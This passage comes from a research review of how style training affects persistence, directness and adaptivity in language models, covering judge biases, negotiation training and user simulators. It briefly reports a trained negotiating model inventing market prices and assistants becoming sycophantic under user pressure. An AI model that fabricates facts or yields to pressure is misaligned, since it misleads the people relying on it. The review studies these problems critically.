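Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (*HAL*, 2026) trained seven assistants with 1 to 72 billion parameters to sound more like people in conversation. They had GPT-5 compare transcripts of people and AI systems, and turned the differences into a score based on 16 traits. Brief, casual replies counted most and small typos also raised the score, so a high score is close to the opposite of polish. The team then used DPO to favour higher-scoring dialogues.

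The score rose in all seven models. The gain had no clear relationship to model size, but the side effects differed somewhat by size. The table shows results on EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 22.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 33.7 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 40.8 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 54.7 | 52.3 |
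| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 58.7 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 58.8 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 63.2 | 62.7 |

The three smallest models improved, and the four largest stayed level or declined slightly. Bai and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their tests, with small models declining and large ones improving. The small models here started with the lowest scores, so they had more room to improve, and the larger models' declines are small enough to be due to chance.

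Hasan and colleagues' score also shows how a reward can unintentionally discourage a trait. It gives negative weight to asking natural follow-up questions and to staying on topic while steering the conversation, which are close to adaptivity and persistence. The weights came from a statistical fit to the transcripts, and a larger model trained on the same score would have the same incentive.

### Politeness that fits the situation

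Size makes a much clearer difference to how well a model chooses polite wording. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) repeated an experiment in which people decide how to give feedback on, for example, a piano performance. The speaker's private opinion ranges from zero to three hearts, and the aim is to be informative, kind, or both. The speaker answers with "was" or "wasn't" followed by "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". People who want to be both informative and kind about a poor performance often choose "wasn't terrible".

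The table shows how closely models' choices matched people's. In each cell the base model comes first and the assistant second.

| Model | Rank correlation with people's choices | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 / 0.17 | 0.052 / 0.061 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.36 / 0.43 | 0.043 / 0.080 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.034 / 0.023 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.028 / 0.033 |

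The correlation rises by about 0.55 between the two Llama sizes, while assistant training adds at most 0.07 in any pair. Most of the ability to match people's politeness therefore seems to come with size, before assistant training begins. But part of the difference arises because the smallest models often couldn't do the multiple-choice task at all. The trend also has exceptions, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reached only 0.41, well below GPT-4o's 0.75.

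Assistant training looks worse in the error column, where the error grew in three of the four pairs. Models tended to pick the same phrase almost every time in a given situation, while people varied. A model that ranks the phrases correctly can still be far too consistent, which raises the error but doesn't necessarily lower the correlation.

Large assistants still struggled to be direct. When the only goal was to be informative about a poor performance, people often said it "was bad", while the models sometimes used softer wording. In a second experiment, three large assistants wrote their own feedback. Human judges preferred it to people's feedback in 66% of comparisons, but the assistants relied too much on hedging and indirectness, even where people would build rapport with a compliment. If models are trained on such preferences, the training could reward hedging in models of any size.

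### Newer models are not just larger ones

Comparisons across sizes often mix models from different generations. Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization*, tested six Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on customer-support messages. They used activation steering to make the replies empathetic or formal, without training the models. They report that empathy and coverage both peaked at intermediate sizes.

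Coverage is the share of details from the customer's message, such as a name or order number, that the reply repeats exactly. It rose with model size within each Llama generation, from 1.2% to 1.6% to 3.7% among the Llama 3 models and from 1.7% to 2.3% between the two Llama 2 chat models. Coverage peaks in the middle of the size range only when the two generations are combined, because the 8-billion-parameter model with the highest coverage is from Llama 3.1, while the 13-billion-parameter model is from the older Llama 2.

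The empathy result is even harder to interpret. The researchers measured empathy by counting words from a list, and the highest score came from a 3-billion-parameter model steered to sound formal. The study provides little evidence on whether larger models are more empathetic, and none on the effects of assistant training.

Model generations can also differ in ways that a trait score would miss. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) argues that older assistants wrote in a more uniform, templated way, as if going through the motions of a conversation. Newer ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, vary their style more and change direction suddenly, but their personalities seem less coherent. This is one reader's impression, but it fits Marks and colleagues' expectation that much longer post-training could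 make models less like a single character.

If nostalgebraist is right, one trait is harder to predict from another in newer models, because the idea that traits come as a set depends on the model having a fairly coherent character. Researchers would also need to sample more conversations from each model, since an assistant might be firm in one and yielding in the next. These changes would not necessarily be effects of size, because newer models may be larger but also have different data and longer training. For the same reason, size may not explain Binz and colleagues' finding that the gap in predicting people's choices widened across Qwen generations. Even models that one company releases together may differ in more than size, as the Gemma sellers did.

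### Which traits seem to benefit from size

The evidence is most encouraging for persistence. In Hong and colleagues' debates, only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters became much less firm after assistant training. Larger models also keep an assigned character for longer. But no one seems to have repeated the counselling experiment on a model above 8 billion parameters, so we don't know whether a larger model would counsel a resistant client better after the same training.

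There is much less reason to expect larger models to stay direct. Large assistants still soften bad news when they should be informative. Larger models didn't reliably keep their accuracy after warmth training either, since Qwen-2.5-32B lost more accuracy than both smaller and larger Llama models.

The results for adaptivity depend on the task. Larger models are better at fitting polite wording to a speaker's aims, with or without assistant training. Larger seller models also gained more against unfamiliar buyers at the standard learning rate, but at a higher rate the advantage of size mostly disappeared among models above the smallest.

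Professionalism and coverage have hardly been tested in this way. A seller who takes more from the buyer isn't necessarily unprofessional, and repeating an order number is a very narrow kind of coverage. There is no good basis yet for predicting how either trait would differ in a larger model.

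## How can a trained habit be told apart from a lack of ability?

Suppose one commercial assistant keeps returning to a subject that the user avoids, and another drops it. Assistant training could explain the difference, but the models probably also differ in size and in the text they learned from, and each company may add default instructions that users don't see. Any of these could make an assistant more or less persistent.

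Even if training is the cause, the second assistant may be unable to persist, or it may persist only when asked. The distinction matters because a sentence in the prompt can often change a habit, while a missing ability calls for more training or a different model.

### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct solution is to start from one base model and vary only the later training. Size and pretraining data are then the same, so they can't explain a difference. Binz and colleagues' comparison of base models with the assistants trained from them has this advantage. It can't show which part of the later training mattered, though, because the developer may have changed the example replies, the rewards and the amount of training at once. A base model may also need sample dialogues in its prompt, and these can affect the trait.

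Developers of some open models publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved after each stage of training. Testing every checkpoint shows when a trait changed. Researchers used this method to trace a rise in OLMo 3's sycophancy to pretraining. However, a stage's effect may depend on earlier training. Preference optimisation had opposite effects on firmness in OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, so a result from one model's checkpoints may not apply to another's.

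Retraining copies of a model in opposite directions tests whether any extra training would have had the same effect. The cold models in the warmth study provided this test, but separating the effects of warmth and coldness also requires a copy retrained on the same material with its tone unchanged.

### Asking the model to show the trait

A simpler test needs no training at all. Researchers measure how often a model persists by default, then tell it to persist and measure again. Here is an invented example:

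| Invented model | Persists by default | Persists when told to |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 65% |
| Large | 40% | 85% |

The small model looks more persistent by default, but the large one is 20 points ahead when they are told to persist. The large model's low default is a habit, because it can persist in most conversations when asked. The instruction didn't change its weights, so the ability must already have been there. The test doesn't show that assistant training created the habit. To find that out, researchers would have to run the same test on a version of the model from before the training.

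The small model's result is harder to interpret. If each percentage comes from 100 conversations, the margin of error on the change is about 13 points, so the 5-point gain could be chance. We also can't conclude that the model is unable to persist in the other 35% of conversations. It may have misinterpreted the instruction, or a strong habit may have overridden it. A differently worded instruction or a worked example might have succeeded.

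This ambiguity arises with real models too. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with no instruction and with seven instructions graded from a strong push in one direction (−3) to a strong push in the other (+3). They measured four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, preferring to be alone or with others, and answering questions beyond the model's knowledge. The questions were deliberately easy so that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability.

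Ability tests usually assume that more is better. With a tendency, too much can be as harmful as too little, so the team modelled success like this:

$$
P = A\;\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\;\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)
$$

- P is the probability that the model answers a question correctly.
- θ is the model's level of the tendency.
- b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the question.
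- a sets how sharply success falls outside that range.
- σ is the logistic function, and A is a scaling factor that makes P equal 1 in the middle of the range.

One question offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average. The team put the suitable range of risk aversion at −3 to +1. With the parameter *a* set to 1.65, a model with a risk aversion of −1 always chooses correctly, while a model at +1 does so 54% of the time and a model at +2 only 17%. Persistence plausibly has a suitable range too, since a counsellor can fail by giving up or by pushing too hard.

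The researchers then found the value of θ that best explained each model's answers. In most cases this value closely matched the instructions, with a correlation of at least 0.9. The exceptions show why failing to follow an instruction doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B followed instructions about colour (0.97) and about answering beyond its knowledge (0.92), but was much less reliable with those about risk (0.41) and introversion (0.30). Since it could clearly follow graded instructions, these failures must have had a more specific cause.

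Instructions to answer beyond its knowledge made Llama 3.2 less cautious, but it remained on the cautious side. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was unable to comply fully or was resisting.

Trying several wordings of the prompt, adding examples and giving the model a little training can help tell a trained habit from a lack of ability. If a few examples bring out the behaviour, the model probably had the ability already. Long training is less informative because it could create a new ability.

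In *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), three models were explicitly asked for explanations that ignored ordinary cause and effect, and they produced them in 80% to 87% of trials. This shows that the models could produce such content, but the 90 trials were exploratory and weren't designed to measure how reliably they could do so. In a test of persistence, researchers would also have to check that a model told to persist doesn't simply become pushy.

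### Allowing for general ability

A more capable model may keep a conversation on course because it follows the conversation better. Researchers with results from many models can try to control for ability, for example by comparing models with similar scores on general tests.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried something similar with individual questions. They used 360 questions, half of which the accompanying text didn't answer, so a model had to hold back on those. A statistical model used ratings of how much each question required 18 abilities to predict which questions a language model would get right. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions averaged 0.68. Adding a rating for how much the question encouraged or required a model to answer beyond its knowledge raised the average to 0.69.

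The team repeated the comparison on six existing tests that were not designed to measure tendencies. Ratings for three tendencies improved predictions of results on a test left out of the analysis. The prediction score rose by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of 12 models. There was no clear gain when the same tests supplied both the training and the evaluation questions. Tendencies therefore seem to explain some failures that ability doesn't, but not many on tests of this kind. The researchers expect them to matter more in long and social tasks, which would include most of the conversations relevant to persistence.

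Statistically controlling for general ability has two weaknesses in studies of assistant training. Training may change general ability, so controlling for it can also remove part of the effect of training. And in a comparison of six or seven commercial models, size, ability and training methods tend to vary together, so there may be too few models to separate their effects.

The tests for measuring these tendencies are also still rough. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides rating guides and test questions for 28 tendencies, including agreeableness and conscientiousness but not persistence or directness. GPT-4o wrote each question for a particular range of the tendency, and GPT-5.1 judged the range without seeing the intended one. The two ranges matched exactly for 31% of the questions, and for 83% the upper and lower limits were each within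 one level of the intended ones.

### Comparing the personalities of finished assistants

A different approach is to describe how assistants behave by default, without trying to explain why. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, do this by giving an AI judge two replies to the same prompt and asking which one shows a trait more. They use 40 traits, such as being polite, being concise or complimenting the user's question. Their measure is called strength:

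$$
\text{strength} = (2p - 1) \times r
$$

Here r is the share of pairs in which the judge finds a difference on the trait, and p is the share of those pairs in which the tested model shows the trait more. If the judge sees a difference in politeness in half of the pairs, and the tested model is more polite in 80% of those, strength is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. Strength ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means no overall tendency.

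The researchers gave 500 prompts to successive versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and compared every reply with GPT-4o's. Some traits changed abruptly between versions. GPT-5-Chat was wordier than GPT-4o (0.23), but its successor, GPT-5.1-Chat, was far less wordy than GPT-4o (−0.85). Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented users' questions much more than GPT-4o did (0.55), but Gemini 3 Pro did so about as often as GPT-4o (−0.03). Across all 40 traits, the largest difference between versions averaged 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini.

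A trait that changes this much between releases is unlikely to be an inevitable result of making a model more capable. But these are finished products, so the comparison can't show which part of their development caused the change.

The choice of judge also matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the main comparisons, and the team repeated them with Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows some of the traits on which the two judges agreed most and least.

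| Trait, compared with GPT-4o | Model tested | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordier | GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Compliments the question more | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| More polite | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.47 | −0.22 |
| More confident statements | GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.12 | 0.44 |

The judges agree about length and compliments, which are fairly easy to spot. They disagree even about the direction of the difference in politeness and confidence, which are closer to polish and directness. People also found these traits hard to judge. When two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs, their agreement on when politeness or confidence was relevant was barely better than chance (kappas of 0.09 and 0.10). So a claim that one assistant is more polite but less direct than another needs more than one judge.

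Findeis and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama 4 Maverick, which are closer to being the same model with different later training. Meta released one version publicly in April 2025, while an experimental version competed on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between models' replies. The experimental version was almost always wordier (0.97), more enthusiastic (0.95) and more complimentary (0.92). It also followed requested output formats somewhat less strictly (−0.14).

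That looks like a small drawback of a livelier manner. However, the team had access only to published replies from the experimental version, so they couldn't test it with other instructions. The contrast could come from different training or from a different default prompt.

The same method can show which traits people reward when choosing between replies. In Chatbot Arena data from 2024, people favoured structured formatting (0.17), wordiness (0.16) and confident statements (0.10), and slightly disfavoured an avoidant tone (−0.07). Politeness made almost no difference (0.01), but people favoured it in another dataset, MultiPref (0.14). Preference data therefore don't always reward courtesy or discourage plain speaking. These are correlations, though, and people may have chosen the confident replies because those replies were also more accurate.

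### What models do when they talk to themselves

One prompt and one reply can't reveal habits that develop over a conversation. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. In self-play, two copies of the same model took opposite sides, so no other model's manner could influence the conversation.

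Ko and Geiping converted each message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style, and subtracted the average for the topic. Conversations began in much the same place but ended in a different region for each model, which they call an attractor. For every model, the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints was at least 1.5 times the spread of its own endpoints. The regions stayed distinct when both copies of a model were neutral discussants instead of opponents, and selected debates ended in similar places each of the three times they were run.

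An LLM judge also scored the models from 0 to 1 on several more familiar traits. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than the others (0.33, against 0.12 for the next highest model). Grok 4.1 agreed the least (0.12), while Nemotron agreed a lot (0.84) and rarely rebutted anything (0.03).

Ko and Geiping then paired different models and measured how far each moved towards its partner's usual endpoint:

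$$
\alpha = \frac{(m - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}
$$

- s_A and s_B are the points where models A and B end up when each talks to itself.
- m is the point where A ends up when it talks to B.
- The dot multiplies matching numbers in two lists and adds the results, and the double bars again give a vector's length.

A value of 0 means A made no progress towards B's endpoint, and 1 means it moved the full distance. Claude Haiku moved least, with an average of 0.27 across five partners, and its partners began to comment more on the conversation. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, but the published results pair it only with GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model. All the models also moved around 0.8 of the distance between the two endpoints in directions unrelated to the partner's endpoint.

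These signatures are good evidence of stable defaults, but they don't directly measure persistence or adaptivity. A model that keeps its own style may be firm, or it may be poor at adjusting to others. In mixed debates, the stated opinions of Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to drift towards neutral, whichever side they had to defend, while Grok's remained strongly supportive. Grok also leaned towards support when it had no assigned side, so its firmness may partly reflect what it would have said anyway. Telling each model to match its partner in some debates and to resist in others would help separate habit from ability.

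### Scores that can imitate a trade-off

Even a well-designed comparison can show a trade-off that isn't there if the measure is faulty. Differences in reply length often cause this. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's counselling replies became 13% shorter after training against confrontation. A judge biased toward long replies might have given them lower persistence scores even if they kept to the goal just as well as before.

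AI judges differ in whether they favor longer replies. Soumik lengthened replies with filler and found that two Gemini judges and a Llama judge preferred the padded versions, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44. Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on a standard set of chat questions, but warns that the result may not hold for other tasks or scoring instructions.

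A preference for longer replies is sometimes justified. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises work suggesting that longer replies are preferred mainly because they contain more information. Adjusting scores for length could therefore hide a loss of coverage. Reporting results both with and without the adjustment is safer.

Judges may also favour models from their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge one another's replies. The team compared how different judges treated the same family, because a judge from a strong family might support its own family more than others simply because its replies were better. Replies from Qwen models won 62.0% of the Qwen judge's support and 54.4% of the other judges' support, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. All four families received more support from their own judge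 than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

The most likely reason is familiar wording. Text from the judges' own family was about twice as predictable to them, word for word, and controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect support. In that study, ten models judged selections of prewritten story elements, which contained none of the models' own wording. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the team controlled for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges whose scores hardly varied.

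However, labelling a selection as the judge's own was enough to raise its score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, compared with labelling it as another model's. Hiding authorship removes the label's influence but may not prevent self-preference in ordinary text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the models' names did little to prevent self-preference in medical evaluations.

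Family bias matters most when the models come from different companies. If a study compares two versions of one model, much of the bias should cancel out. Some could remain if one version learned from replies written by models in the judge's own family, because its wording would then be more familiar to the judge.

Scores near the top of a scale, like Qwen3-8B's for persistence in the counselling study, cause a different error. If training makes some replies more persistent and others less so, the scale records the losses but misses most of the gains. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term saturation for this reduced ability to tell models apart.

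Some judges make the problem worse. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that some judges rated even the worse reply in a pair between 7 and 8 on average. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), Qwen3 judges scored most mathematical solutions near 10, while GPT-OSS judges used much more of the ten-point scale.

The test material can also be the problem. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), scores bunched together when judges rated model answers of reference quality and spread out when they rated the output of real systems. This suggests testing persistence with clients who resist harder, as well as comparing replies directly.

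Finally, the scoring instructions may treat pushiness as persistence. In this invented example, training makes a counsellor gentler without making it give up more often:

| Replies out of 100 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the goal, gently | 60 | 85 |
| Keeps the goal, harshly | 30 | 5 |
| Drops the goal | 10 | 10 |

The counsellor keeps the goal in 90 replies both times. But if a judge gives 3 points to a harsh push, 2 to a gentle one and 0 to a dropped goal, the average falls from 2.10 to 1.85. The study would report that gentleness had reduced persistence, when the counsellor had only become less harsh. Making the judge quote the words that pursue the goal, as Chen and colleagues did, reduces this risk. Counting harsh and gentle replies separately also helps, because it shows which kind has become rarer.

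## Can a model be given both polish and the other traits?

Bargaining is a good place to look for training that improves both polish and another trait, because a negotiator has to stay on good terms with the other side without giving in.

### Negotiators that became firmer and stayed polite

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3-4B, a finished 4-billion-parameter assistant that bargained badly. In one game, it was buying an item listed at $275 and had a private target of $209. It opened by offering $209, which left it no room to bargain, and ended up paying the full $275.

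The team at Microsoft Research trained separate copies of this model on six tasks. These were two games about dividing items (Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo), two about haggling over a price (Craigslist and Marketplace), a negotiation over a job contract, and the scheduling of a meeting. For most tasks, they used reinforcement learning from the start. For the two haggling games, they first trained the model on example negotiations, because it rarely opened with a low offer on its own and so couldn't learn that low offers work.

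The reward depended only on the final deal. For a buyer on Craigslist it was:

$$
r = \frac{p_{\text{list}} - p_{\text{deal}}}{p_{\text{list}} - p_{\text{target}}}
$$

- p_list is the listed price and p_target is the buyer's private target.
- p_deal is the price the two sides agree on. Values of r below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1.

Paying $275 in the example therefore earns no reward. After training, the model offered $150 and then $165, turned down $250, and bought the item for $190, which earns the full reward of 1. Across the six tasks, its average score rose from 0.39 to 0.62, about the same as GPT-4.1's. The newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.71.

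In the games that Hua and colleagues analysed, the original assistant explicitly rejected offers in 0% to 3% of its actions. After training, explicit rejections rose to about 14% of its actions in Deal or No Deal and 20% in the job negotiation, and they usually came with a counter-offer or an explanation of which terms were unacceptable.

The table shows how the model's wording changed. The first figure in each cell is the share of messages with courteous language, and the second is the share with firm language, such as "final offer".

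| Game | Original assistant | After imitation only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaSiNo | 16% / 1% | 10% / 4% | 59% / 11% |
| Job negotiation | 35% / 2% | 12% / 7% | 40% / 43% |
| Craigslist | 53% / 3% | 15% / 3% | 51% / 23% |
| Deal or No Deal | 8% / 2% | 15% / 23% | 36% / 2% |

The final model was both more polite and firmer than the original assistant in CaSiNo and the job negotiation. On Craigslist it became firmer and stayed about as polite, and in Deal or No Deal only its politeness rose. For Craigslist and the job negotiation, reinforcement learning started from the imitation-trained copy, which had become much less polite, and made it both more polite and firmer.

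So these models were firm without losing their courtesy, even though their reward didn't include courtesy. Polite messages may have won better deals, which would have rewarded politeness indirectly. But the other side was usually another language model, which might respond to politeness differently from a person.

The measure of courtesy is also shallow. The failed seller in Tabacof and Joglekar's study began more than half its turns with "I appreciate" while repeating the same refusal, and it would probably have scored highly on a count of courteous wording. The figures also don't show that individual messages were both polite and firm. In the job negotiation, the 40% and the 43% could in principle be entirely different messages, although Hua and colleagues report that the two kinds of language generally appeared together.

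### From bargaining to advice

Training a model on one kind of negotiation didn't reliably improve it at another. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.17 to 0.49, but training on meeting schedules lowered the Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.17 and the job negotiation score from 0.48 to 0.31. We should expect even less transfer to advice or counselling, whose aims differ more from those of negotiation.

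A negotiator is firm on behalf of someone else, against a party with opposing interests. A counsellor is trying to help the person who resists, so a hard-won concession may be worthless. Success in counselling is also much harder to score, because a client's drinking may take months to change, whereas a program can calculate the value of a used-car deal at once. *When Clients Stop Following* notes that reinforcement learning for counselling has mostly optimised single replies or short exchanges, and has rarely treated a client's resistance as something to plan for.

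The buyer's training also led it to make up some market prices, which would be unacceptable in an adviser. References to market prices rose from 4% of its Craigslist messages to 30% after imitation, although the game supplied no such prices. A measure of persistence would give a high score to a counsellor that invented health statistics to keep a client on the subject.

The form of the refusals may be more useful than the bargaining skill. Rejecting an offer while proposing an alternative resembles the gentle push in counselling, which accepts the client's reluctance without giving up the goal. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutors also improved when the reward covered the outcome of the whole conversation as well as their conduct. Both results suggest rewarding what a conversation achieves instead of how agreeable each reply sounds.

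### Practising with realistic users

Training a model on whole conversations requires a conversation partner, and developers usually have an AI assistant play the user. Naous and colleagues found that these simulated users are too cooperative, which could leave the model unprepared for people who change their minds or explain themselves badly.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether this matters. They trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. Some copies practised with Qwen2.5-14B playing a user. Another practised with a version of that model that they had trained on messages from real ChatGPT users. Two AI judges, who knew what the simulated user wanted, scored each conversation.

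The team then compared the trained assistants with the original on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real requests, each with a checklist. They also compared two of the trained assistants with the original in conversations with people. Each figure is a win rate against the original.

| Practice partner | WildBench | People |
|---|---|---|
| Model playing a user, basic prompt | 55% | 51% |
| The same, with real opening messages | 60% | – |
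| The same, with a persona such as "be impatient" | 61% | – |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 68% | 58% |

The 283 participants worked on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement for at least five turns, choosing between two assistants' replies at each turn. They showed no clear preference between the original assistant and the one trained with a basic role-player (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). They preferred the assistant trained with the realistic user to the original, and chose it over the one trained with the role-player in 57% of direct comparisons.

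Using a larger model as the role-player made no significant difference. But when Suh and colleagues instead used a 32-billion-parameter model trained on real users' messages, the assistant's WildBench win rate rose to 75%. A more capable role-player probably writes more fluent messages without behaving more like a real user.

The assistant trained with the basic role-player had also learned to suit that partner. It scored 88.5 out of 100 with the role-player but 72.9 with the realistic user. The assistant trained with the realistic user scored 82.5 with that user and 88.7 with the role-player, so learning to handle difficult users didn't make it worse with easy ones.

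Participants' comments give a rough idea of which traits changed. They liked the role-player's assistant for its thorough, clean drafts, but often said it was stiff and used too many bullet points. They described the realistic user's assistant as more natural and more attentive to context, which suggests better adaptivity, but some found its replies too long when they wanted something brief. The original was concise and direct but could lose track of earlier details.

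The realistic partner therefore seems to have made the assistant more adaptive without making it less polished, though possibly less brief. Suh and colleagues summarised these comments without counting them, and they tested only the most basic role-player with people. The better role-players did better on WildBench and might have done better with people too.

### Setting a trait by prompt or by training

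Adding an instruction to the prompt takes much less work than training, and in earlier experiments it could raise attunement or restore a weakened style. But models don't always follow such instructions well. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) tried to make three models answer in a conversational tone suitable for speech. With a detailed instruction, 23% to 46% of replies met their standard, compared with 97% to 98% after imitation training on 9,000 examples.

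With only 100 training examples, two OpenAI models reached about 90%, while the small Llama model ranged from 23% to 95% depending on the training settings. The trained models' answers also stayed close in meaning to the reference answers.

The standard, however, was a readability score of at least 60. Such scores reward short words and sentences, so a reply could pass without sounding natural. The researchers had also selected the training examples by that score, which gave training an advantage. Restack, which sells tools for deploying custom models, sponsored the work. The study provides good evidence that training can fix a narrow habit of style, but little evidence about whether training is better for a trait like persistence, where the right behaviour depends on the other person.

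Training may also leave a trait that later instructions can't fully remove. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used DPO to give four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters one of two Myers-Briggs personalities. A "Thinking" model favours logic and consistency, and a "Feeling" model favours empathy and personal values. The researchers then instructed each trained model to adopt the opposite personality.

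In one test, the model interprets indirect replies. For example, if someone invites a friend to a party and the friend mentions an early meeting, the model has to label the reply as yes, no, it depends, or unclear. The results below are for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

| Version of the model | Replies it called unclear |
|---|---|
| Original | 24% |
| Original, instructed to be Thinking | 3% |
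| Trained to be Feeling | 72% |
| Trained to be Feeling, instructed to be Thinking | 33% |

The instruction removed most of the training's effect, but the model still labeled far more replies unclear than the original did with the same instruction. This trait resembles a loss of directness. Training for empathy made the model much less likely to commit to an interpretation, and its accuracy on this test fell from 59% to 24%. All four models changed in this direction, though Qwen2.5-7B moved only from 64% to 67%.

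On the questionnaire, the Feeling version of this Llama model chose the Feeling answer 83% of the time by default and 11% of the time when told to be Thinking, well below the original model's 63%. Anyone who checked only the questionnaire would have concluded that the instruction had completely replaced the trained personality, and would have missed what remained of the training.

In 74% of 138 comparisons, the trained shift kept its direction under an opposing instruction, and in the rest it reversed. The 74% is somewhat high because Liu and colleagues counted a trait as retained even when the training or the instruction had produced no net change. Without about two dozen such cases, the share is roughly two-thirds. Qwen2.5-7B accounted for 16 of the 36 reversals, so how well a trait persists depends on the model.

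Instructions also lowered accuracy on school science questions in all six tests, by up to 5.7 percentage points, while training changed nearly all scores on standard tests by less than 1.2 points. Hua and colleagues saw a similar contrast between instructing and training their negotiator. Telling the untrained model to infer the other side's preferences and predict its next move lowered its average score on four games from 0.45 to 0.35. Training it on examples of such reasoning raised the score to 0.55, compared with 0.50 for training on the same kind of examples without the reasoning.

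Training sets a default manner more reliably than instructions do, at least in small models, but a strongly trained manner may persist when a user asks for something else. A company whose customers want different degrees of bluntness may therefore do better with light training and clear instructions.

Instructing a model to correct one fault can also introduce another. *FIGS* scores ten-message conversations separately on sycophancy and on whether the model acknowledges the user's feelings appropriately. Its measure of sycophancy includes giving in to pressure and making the answer hard to find. Eight widely used models tended to yield to the user under sustained pressure. When told to put accuracy first, they tended to become cold. An evaluation that scored only sycophancy would have shown the improvement but missed the coldness.

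### Rewarding several qualities at once

Developers who want two traits can train for both explicitly. Some methods only set how much of one trait to trade for the other. Others produce a model that is better on one trait and no worse on the other than any previously available model.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* points out that with a weighted sum of scores, every new set of weights requires another training run and another copy of the model. Conditioning avoids this by giving the weights to a single model as part of its input, so a user can change the balance without retraining. A model trained this way in *Beyond Compromise* (2026) gave more detailed and informative replies as the weight on helpfulness rose. A counselling service could in principle use this to adjust how persistent a model is with each client. But changing the weights only selects a balance between traits, so any improvement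 in both has to come from the training.

Another approach is to train one model per quality and merge them. Since the models share a starting point, developers can add up the changes that each training run made:

$$
\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda_1(\theta_1 - \theta_0) + \lambda_2(\theta_2 - \theta_0)
$$

- θ₀ is the list of the starting model's weights.
- θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights after training for each quality, for example courtesy and persistence.
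- λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each change to include.

Merging requires no further training, so developers can try many values of λ quickly. *Personality Vector* (2025) applies merging to personality traits. But both training runs adjust the same weights, so their changes can interfere with each other, and the merged model may lose part of the effect of each run.

Another way to combine specialists, which takes more computation, is to have one model learn from all of them. Hua and colleagues had a single negotiator model play each specialist's game while that specialist corrected its output. After 60 training steps, its average score rose from 0.46 to 0.60, close to the specialists' 0.62. It did at least as well as the specialists at Deal or No Deal and scheduling, but worse at the other four tasks.

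They also trained one model on the six tasks in sequence. It averaged 0.63 with a carefully chosen order and 0.56 with a deliberately bad one, so the same rewards can produce a better or worse compromise depending on the order in which the model learns the skills. These scores measure success at different tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about combining traits in one conversation.

Developers can also set a minimum for one quality while improving another. For example, a company might want the most pleasant assistant that still keeps a conversation on its goal. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method that does this with preference pairs. In tests on models with 1.3 billion parameters, the resulting models did at least as well as those from competing methods on every objective and better on at least one. However, the objectives were broad ones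 such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Comfort and guidance at the right time

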